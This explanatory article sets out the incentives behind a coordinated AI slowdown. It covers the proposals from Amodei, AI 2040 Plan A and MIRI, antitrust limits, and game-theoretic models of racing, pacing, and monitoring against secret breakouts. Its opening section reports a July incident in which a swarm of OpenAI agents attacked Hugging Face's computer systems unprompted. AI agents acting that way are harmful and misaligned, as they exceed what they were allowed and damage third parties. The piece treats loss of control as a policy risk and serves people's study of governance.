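# Incentives and Mutual Expectations in a Coordinated AI Slowdown

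## What is a coordinated AI slowdown, and who would take part?

A coordinated AI slowdown is an arrangement in which two or more rival AI developers or governments each limit development on condition that the others do. The idea has been debated publicly since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technological threats to humanity, called on AI companies to pause training for six months. It became an active political issue in 2026. That September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

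The parties to a slowdown are the companies and governments it binds. Keeping the agreement is a separate problem from signing it, because each party gives something up every month it complies and has to judge from outside whether its rivals are giving up the same. A party defects if it breaks the agreed limits, openly or in secret. Racing means developing AI at full speed whatever the others do.

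### Pausing, pacing and holding back a release

People use "slowdown" for several things that differ in what stops. In a pause, all work to raise AI capability stops, though safety research may continue. Pacing lets capability keep rising, but no faster than safety research and institutions can keep up with, and Amodei says explicitly that it does not mean halting the training of models. In a delayed release, research and training continue, but the company keeps the resulting model from the public. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, seems to have had delayed release in mind when he responded to Amodei. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public use. Withholding them is a poor substitute for pacing,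 because a company can still use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments that bring the next model closer.

A company or a country can do any of these things alone. But if the party with the most capable AI (the leader) slows down alone, a party behind it (a follower) can catch up. The catch-up time is how long a follower at full speed needs to reach the capability at which the leader stopped, and most estimates of it are short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around six months for the nearest Chinese company if the United States paused by itself. Amodei gave similar figures in November 2026, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve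 months ahead of Chinese models. These are guesses about a gap that keeps changing, but nobody in the debate seems to think a follower would need years to catch up.

### The parties

The obvious participants are the frontier companies, which build the most capable models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta in the United States, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A deal among the American companies would be the quickest to make but would leave China out. A deal between the American and Chinese governments would apply to the companies through each country's laws. Scher and colleagues think these two states could bring in or hold back almost everyone else, and would need to, because a two-country agreement without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

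Chip-producing states would matter because, although they are not close to leading AI development themselves, they could withhold hardware from anyone who broke the agreement, or supply it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few places can make the chips or the machines used to produce them, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

### Why antitrust law comes into it

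The simplest version, an agreement among the companies themselves, may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has this form. A company that pauses on its own runs little legal risk, because it has agreed with no one. If companies instead sign separate contracts with a common auditor, who would test models and trigger the pauses, the risk is somewhere in between.

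Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection that might make a pause last would also prove in court that an agreement existed. The companies could not count on a safety defence, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineers' association's argument that competition on price would endanger the public. A statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

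AI companies were sued over a coordinated slowdown before they had agreed to one. Nine days after Amodei's essay appeared, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" comes from Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the incumbents. Justice Department officials were friendlier and suggested that existing law already allows some cooperation on safety.

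That reassurance is more limited than it seems. Officials have in mind a 2014 policy statement on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement does not necessarily settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, existing statutory protection for joint research is also only partial. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection.

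### Three designs

Amodei's proposal is the mildest of the three leading designs, and starts with the companies. Each would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-level access, to check that it follows its stated safety practices, somewhat as bank supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The proposal also includes coordination with China, as far as verification allows. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), goes further and asks for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable new model could not be used to help build its successors for an initial 60 to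 90 days, except for safety work, and regulators could block the training of models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds, leaving them to a qualified agency. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the research group of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, and is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal in 2029, which grows to include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Capability rises to the level of top human experts, the parties pause there in 2035, and they restart in 2040, ten years after superintelligence (AI far beyond humans at every mental task) would otherwise have arrived. The pause could continue if AI safety remained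 unsolved in 2040. Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026): buy time, make AI research fully transparent, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the plan reversible. Computing power keeps accumulating during the deal, so a race that resumed after a collapse would go faster than the one the parties had stopped. To keep the plan reversible, data centres built after the signing should therefore be destroyed if the deal fails. The AI Futures Project gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

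The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, would stop much sooner. Its draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is closer to the complete and permanent pause that *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls "Plan S", though MIRI's halt would end once superintelligence could be built safely, which could take decades. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. Existing models could stay in use. The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms get more out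 of the same computation, and it would track chips. A defector would face sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption of its project. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

The designs disagree sharply about whether the leader should keep its lead. Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead, and would limit China's access to chips in the meantime. Plan A deliberately lets followers catch up. MIRI lists the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of its treaty and accepts it. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead could accept Amodei's position, but would have to be very frightened to accept the other two.

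### What exists in December 2026

No agreement now in force obliges rival companies or governments to develop AI more slowly. There are only requests, pledges and conversations, and some voluntary restraint by companies.

In July, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development deliberately (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*), but the statement does not itself limit development. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. This does not limit development either, though it could help a company prove that it was keeping to a limit. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the access falls short of what the companies promised because they have intellectual property to protect. Musk endorsed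 Amodei ("Dario is right") but did not commit to anything. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document from September, advocates oversight similar to Amodei's first step but does not specify how fast development should go.

Anthropic is limiting its own development, but it is doing so alone. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker adds that Anthropic bars each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days and has put general releases of new frontier models on hold. Amodei calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI's pauses in training after the July incident were also its own decision. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom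 Bunker.

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would take the dialogue forward there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and warning each other of serious incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement restricts one use of AI but does not limit its development. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,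 and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Chip controls may well slow Chinese development, but they are a form of competition, since the US offers no restraint in return. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Beijing dismissed Amodei's first essay as fearmongering. Singer suspects that China's position could change if its companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban superintelligence but has not become law.

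### Two games

Whether rivals could sustain a slowdown depends on what each would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, describes this using payoffs and equilibria. A payoff is a number for how much a party likes an outcome, taking everything into account, including profit, security and the risk of disaster. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own.

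Take two companies, A and B, that must each hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better. They make up a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because it does not change the payoffs.

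Now suppose that each company thinks a lone racer would quite likely lose control of what it built. Racing past a rival who has stopped is then worth less than stopping together, and the result is an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A wants to do whatever B does, whether that is holding back or racing. Both holding back and both racing are equilibria, and which one the companies end up in depends on what they expect of each other, so they can end up racing even if both want the slowdown. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. A's average payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If holding back while B races is much worse for A, say −4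 instead of 1, A needs to be about 86% sure that B will hold back.

The harm of being left behind depends partly on time, which the tables leave out. A real slowdown would last months or years, and a violation might stay hidden for part of that time. The detection lag is the time between a violation and its discovery by the other parties. The response window is the time a compliant party has to respond effectively to a secret advance. If the lag is longer than the window, the defector may achieve a breakout, a secret advance that gives it a decisive lead before the others can respond.

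It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. No company paused after the 2023 letter. Felstead's explanation is that none could be confident the others would follow, which is how an assurance game fails. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much. If so, stopping together was worth little to anyone, and mistrust isn't needed to explain why no company paused. The companies' statements are not much better as evidence. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would say that sincerely, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by saying it if its rivals believed it and stopped.

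## When is holding back in each party's own interest?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But the answers, like Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down, would also fit a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a party would do if it were sure its rival was holding back.

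### What a lone racer gains

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the question to a single inequality. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, how to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most work of economic or military value. The baseline strategy is careful, and the accelerated strategy takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country reaches AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

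Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter (the numbers are invented). One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

In the example, if the rival stays on baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected prize from 6 to 8 and costs *c*. In general, the gain in expected prize is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The dividing line in the example is therefore *c* = 2.

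Factors other than danger can also move a country across that line. When *c* is 1, the example is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the value of coming second from 2 to 7 reduces the gain from accelerating to 0.75 and turns the game into an assurance game, although neither country perceives more danger. A country would have less reason to break an agreement if it expected to share in the benefits of its rival's AGI, or if accelerating barely improved its odds of being first.

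However, racing is the best reply to a rival that races, whatever the value of *c*. In the right-hand column, where the rival races, the country loses *c* whatever it does, because its rival has already created the danger, so it may as well improve its odds. Both countries racing is therefore always an equilibrium in the RAND model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similarly bleak result for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes this worse, because more of the total goes to speed.

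The RAND report also has a version in which the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives. Suppose they face the prisoner's dilemma above, with *c* at 1, and interim profits are the same whatever they do. Both promise to stay on baseline, and to accelerate for good if either accelerates. A defector then gets a head start for only one round. If AGI doesn't arrive in that round, the rival accelerates too and the odds return to even, but both will still bear the cost when AGI comes. By the report's formula, keeping the promise is in each country's interest as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below a half. Higher interim profits for a lone accelerator would lower that threshold. The result assumes that each country can see what the other did last round.

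*c* is awkward to argue about because people usually discuss the danger of AI as a probability. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses a probability instead. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, *D* the harm if the winner loses control, and *q* the chance of that happening. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets zero. A lone builder expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is better than zero only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. The parties are in a prisoner's dilemma if *q* is below the threshold and in an assurance game if it is above.

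The harm of losing the race does not appear in this formula. The essay uses this point to answer Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued on social media in 2026 that the race cannot be called off because a side that stopped would lose everything if its rival secretly built an AI it could control. If both sides really stop, neither loses, so fear of losing gives neither side a reason to cheat against a rival that complies. That fear still matters because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will stop before it stops too. In the RAND model, the value of second place does affect the temptation to cheat, because "baseline" countries keep developing AGI and one of them still comes second. Making second place more valuable would therefore help sustain an agreement on pacing, but would do much less to discourage a party from breaking a complete pause.

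The crossover depends heavily on *W*, and people disagree about its value. A commenter on the essay points out that fast progress could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thought like that might value winning as highly as he feared doom, and would then want to race alone at any risk below 50%.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) claims that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium even when the parties take catastrophic risk fully into account, partly because states see falling behind as a certain, immediate loss and catastrophe as a possible, later one. That may well describe many governments, but it means their perceived *c* is low. The claim is less convincing for parties that do take the risk seriously. The paper stresses that existential risk falls on everyone, including the winners, and concludes that everyone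 would be better off with restraint. But a party that abandons restraint alone also faces this risk, and if the risk is large enough, doing so is against its own interest.

### Can one side's caution make everyone safer?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful than RAND. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they find that a state may want to stop even while its rival races. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but readers can check its algebra in an appendix.

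Each of two states either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* now means the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which does harm *C* to both states, while a state that wins after pausing has no chance of losing control. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but this effect is smaller when there is more uncertainty (σ) about whether and how superintelligence can be built.

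The important difference from RAND is where the danger comes from. Abraham and colleagues count the full harm as soon as either country accelerates. For Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses while its rival races might still win. When the states are evenly matched and σ is 0.1, the pausing state wins about 18% of the time, so its caution lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this small reduction is worth more to the state than the better odds of winning it would get by racing.

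This produces two thresholds for *C* instead of one. Below the first, racing is the only stable outcome. Between them, both racing and pausing are stable. Above the second, only pausing is. For evenly matched states the paper's formulas give:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Only racing is stable if *C* is below | Only pausing is stable if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
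| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a state that considers catastrophe about nine times as bad as a safe win is good would stop without any agreement. A state that puts the ratio at five would stop only if its rival did. A better second prize lowers both thresholds, as RAND's analysis would suggest. More uncertainty also lowers them, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage.

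Roussel and colleagues call the three outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. A fourth, Subversion, appears when the states are unequal. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both behave alike, and *C* is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, each regardless of what the other does.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a one-in-ten chance of very bad outcomes. A more serious problem is that the formulas leave out the delay a pause would cause. When both states pause, each still has an even chance of a safe win, and the win is worth as much as it would have been in a race. RAND's baseline strategy also leaves out this delay, so both models understate what states give up by holding back.

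Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are raising their estimates of the cost of losing control. They cite the 2023 open letter, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is decent evidence that people in the West worry more than they did, but weak evidence of how a government, particularly the one in Beijing, would weigh *C* against supremacy. Roussel and colleagues themselves think that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

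### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) appeared in September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's first essay, and includes the cost of delay in its model. Two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk grows or stays the same as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

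A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if both advance. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and each can always see how capable the other is. Each cares only about its own profits, so a disaster matters to it only because those profits stop.

Since the risk changes as a race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. Let *R* be the value of both firms racing forever from the safety threshold, per unit of current profit. If the hazard were a constant λ, *R* would equal 1/(*r* − α + β + λ). The effective hazard is the λ that makes this formula give the true value of racing:

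λ_eff = 1/*R* − (*r* − α + β)

Theorem 1 of the paper compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. A firm that races advances 1 − *g* more per unit of time than one that paces at speed *g*. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace, so when the hazard is below this first cutoff, joint racing is worth more to them than joint pacing. The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. Pacing then lowers the firm's profit growth by (1 − *g*)α, because it gives up its own progress and the rival does not slow down in return.

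Take α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot pace forever in any equilibrium. Threats don't change this, because a firm that races from the threshold gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, and at this level of danger it prefers that to pacing.

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. One firm is on the safety threshold, and the other is 0.1 units of capability behind. Suppose the follower will race whatever the leader does. If the leader races too, it keeps its lead, and its prospects are worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it paces, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then there is no danger, and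 the leader's profits hold steady because its own progress adds as much as the follower's takes away. This period is worth about 0.150 to the leader. The race then resumes with the firms level, which is worth another 0.189 after discounting. The total is 0.3396, slightly less than 0.3448, so the leader would rather race.

If the follower also paces after catching up, the first 0.2 units of time are unchanged, but the period afterwards is worth about 0.220 instead of 0.189, and the leader's total payoff from the same slowdown is about 0.370. The leader should therefore slow down if it expects the follower to pace, and race otherwise. But it has to decide before it knows what the follower will do, and it will have given up its lead by the time it finds out.

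Above 1, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that always races, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while, because the safe interval is worth more than the ground it loses. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but the firms may not reach it from every starting point. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth during which disaster could still strike. The firms might therefore refuse to begin a slowdown at a late stage, even if they would have kept to one at an early stage.

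### What makes pacing easier to sustain

Faster safety progress helps because a firm that paces then gives up less. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. If any capability above the threshold carries a constant hazard of 0.45, the firms can only race when *g* is 0.5, but universal racing is no longer an equilibrium when *g* is 0.8. Money spent on safety research may thus do more for an agreement than money spent on persuading rivals of the danger, if the research actually moves the threshold. The benefit is more limited where risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then also makes the race less dangerous, since capability pulls away more slowly, and racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* comes to 1.

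*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* shows (Proposition 1) that patience (a lower discount rate) favours pacing if the hazard rises as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience does not affect the cutoffs. The proposition also shows that a higher hazard at every distance favours pacing.

In Proposition 3, the firms agree to pace, and to race forever if either breaks the agreement. As long as the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, this agreement sustains permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will pass through. The firms would carry out the threat because racing is the best reply to racing at these hazard levels. The racing equilibrium therefore helps to support pacing, since a firm considering defection compares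 pacing with the race its defection would start, and in the middle region the race is worse.

This reverses one of RAND's conclusions. In the one-shot game, a bigger gap between first and second place strengthens the temptation to accelerate. Here, if the hazard is constant, raising β (the damage a rival's progress does) from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, so pacing becomes sustainable at lower levels of danger. The cutoff falls because fiercer rivalry makes a renewed race more damaging to both parties, and a defector cannot stay ahead of a rival that responds at once. If the rival learns of the defection only after a lag, the defector builds a lead and the threat of a renewed race deters less.

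### Does fear only lower the cap?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that fear makes an agreement stable. On this view, governments that are frightened of AI will agree on a lower cap on capability, but each will be as tempted as before to gain an advantage by going slightly above whatever cap they chose.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* is a good test of this because it asks where two firms would stop if each could see the other stop. The firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Further development adds danger, and stopping ends it. Fudenberg and Koh find a ceiling, the level at which a firm would not take another step even if its rival stayed frozen. No equilibrium goes past the ceiling. Greater danger lowers it, and everyone can accept that part of the objection. A cap at the ceiling would leave neither firm tempted to go on, but a lower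 cap would tempt both. If both firms plan to stop together below the ceiling, each does better by going on after the other stops, so the plan fails.

The cap that would be best for both firms is indeed below the ceiling. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a growing prize. When both advance, their shares stay the same and profits grow at a rate of 0.3. When one advances alone, it also takes share from the other, and its profits grow at 0.8. Together they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, but each would go on alone until it reached 0.8. With a starting hazard of 0.2, the best joint cap is about 1.0 on the capability scale and the ceiling is about 3.5. If AI is 50% more dangerous, with a starting hazard of 0.3, the best cap falls to zero and the ceiling to about 2.5. The range in which each firm is tempted to advance alone is still about 2.5 wide,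 as the objection predicts.

This changes as the danger increases further. The best cap cannot fall below the point where the firms already stand, but the ceiling keeps falling, and the two meet at a starting hazard of 0.8. Neither firm then wants to take the next step, whatever the other does. So the objection holds when fear is moderate but not when it is extreme. A firm's choice depends on how dangerous the *next* step seems compared with what the firm would gain by taking it alone. Firms can believe that superintelligence will be dangerous one day and still be tempted to build something slightly better now.

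The objection also leaves out the rival's response. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm that has stopped can't start again, so it can't punish a defector, but in the September model it can restart and punish one. With the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2 and *r* = 3, and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.4. A firm that raced would get about 0.417 if its rival kept pacing forever, but only 0.345 if the rival responded immediately. Between the two cutoffs, then, the parties want to exceed the cap but keep to it because they expect a response. Above the second cutoff, a firm has nothing to gain from exceeding the cap even if its rival never responds.

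That second cutoff could be very high in practice. Nobody has estimated α or β for real AI companies, but the cutoffs can be expressed as annual risks. Suppose that joint racing would make profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than joint pacing, and that slowing down alone would cost a firm 20 points a year. Pacing could then be an equilibrium only if the firms believed that racing carried an effective hazard of at least 0.05 a year, or roughly a 5% annual chance of disaster. They would have to believe the chance was about 18% a year for the temptation to race to disappear. With these numbers, firms that cared only about their own profits would race despite a 1% annual risk of losing control of AI, a risk that would horrify most people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else.

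## How does the temptation to defect change as a pause goes on?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms see each other's progress immediately, but real governments would learn of a violation late, if at all. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the longer both sides comply, the less time a country would have to answer a secret advance by its rival. A pause like the one in Plan A stops work on more capable AI but not the construction of data centres, so a country that cheats in the third year has far more computing power than one that cheats in the first month.

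Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is a preprint from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. Readers can check the game below by hand.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan considers a leader and a follower moving between two milestones. At the first, AI automates machine-learning engineering, and at the second, it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year if AI capability stays the same.

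The follower starts six months behind and catches up by doing its own research and by copying the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. It slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so a follower whose leader has halted must close the last of the gap mostly through its own research. It therefore needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag.

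A simplified version gives a formula. Suppose the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is *G* when the leader halts. The catch-up time is then

*T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

Now suppose both countries pause. Neither country's capability changes, so an inspector would measure the same gap after two years as on the first day. But *a*, the speed at which the follower could advance by itself, has quadrupled by then. If the follower then starts a secret programme, it initially advances about 55% faster than it could have at the start of the pause, and it slows down much less as it nears the leader's level.

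In the full model, the catch-up time is 12 months on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months at month 12 and 5.74 months at month 24. It would approach zero if the pause went on long enough and computing power kept growing. Inspections therefore have to get faster as the pause goes on. A system that found any secret programme within ten months would be fast enough for one that began on the first day, but could be more than a month too late for one that began at month 12.

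### What it costs to deter a secret advance

Gan then asks whether two governments would keep to the pause. The payoffs are the same for both, and these are one country's:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Survival is worth 1 to each government, and strategic control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one gains sole control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A government in a mutual pause therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful defector gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

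This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0 each. With monitoring, a country that advances in secret runs the risk that its rival finds out in time and restarts, which leaves both of them in the race. Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings per month that a secret programme would produce, and let *w* be the response window in months. The chance that the defector escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

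3.2 e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), which is about 0.383. The least monitoring that deters is therefore 0.383/*w*.

In the main example restarting takes no time, so the window for answering the follower is the whole catch-up time. On the first day this window is 12 months, and *m* has to be at least 0.0319. At this intensity a secret programme would go unnoticed for 31 months on average, and the chance of catching it within the window is only 32%. That is enough to deter cheating because, compared with complying, a country loses 1.5 if its rival catches it and gains only 0.7 if it escapes.

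Both countries also have to accept the monitoring. It lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, while a mutual pause raises it by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The minimum *m* that deters defection reaches this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9, and after that no level of monitoring both deters defection and is acceptable to the two countries.

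| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Payoff from complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would leave each country with 0.70, and a race pays 1.0.

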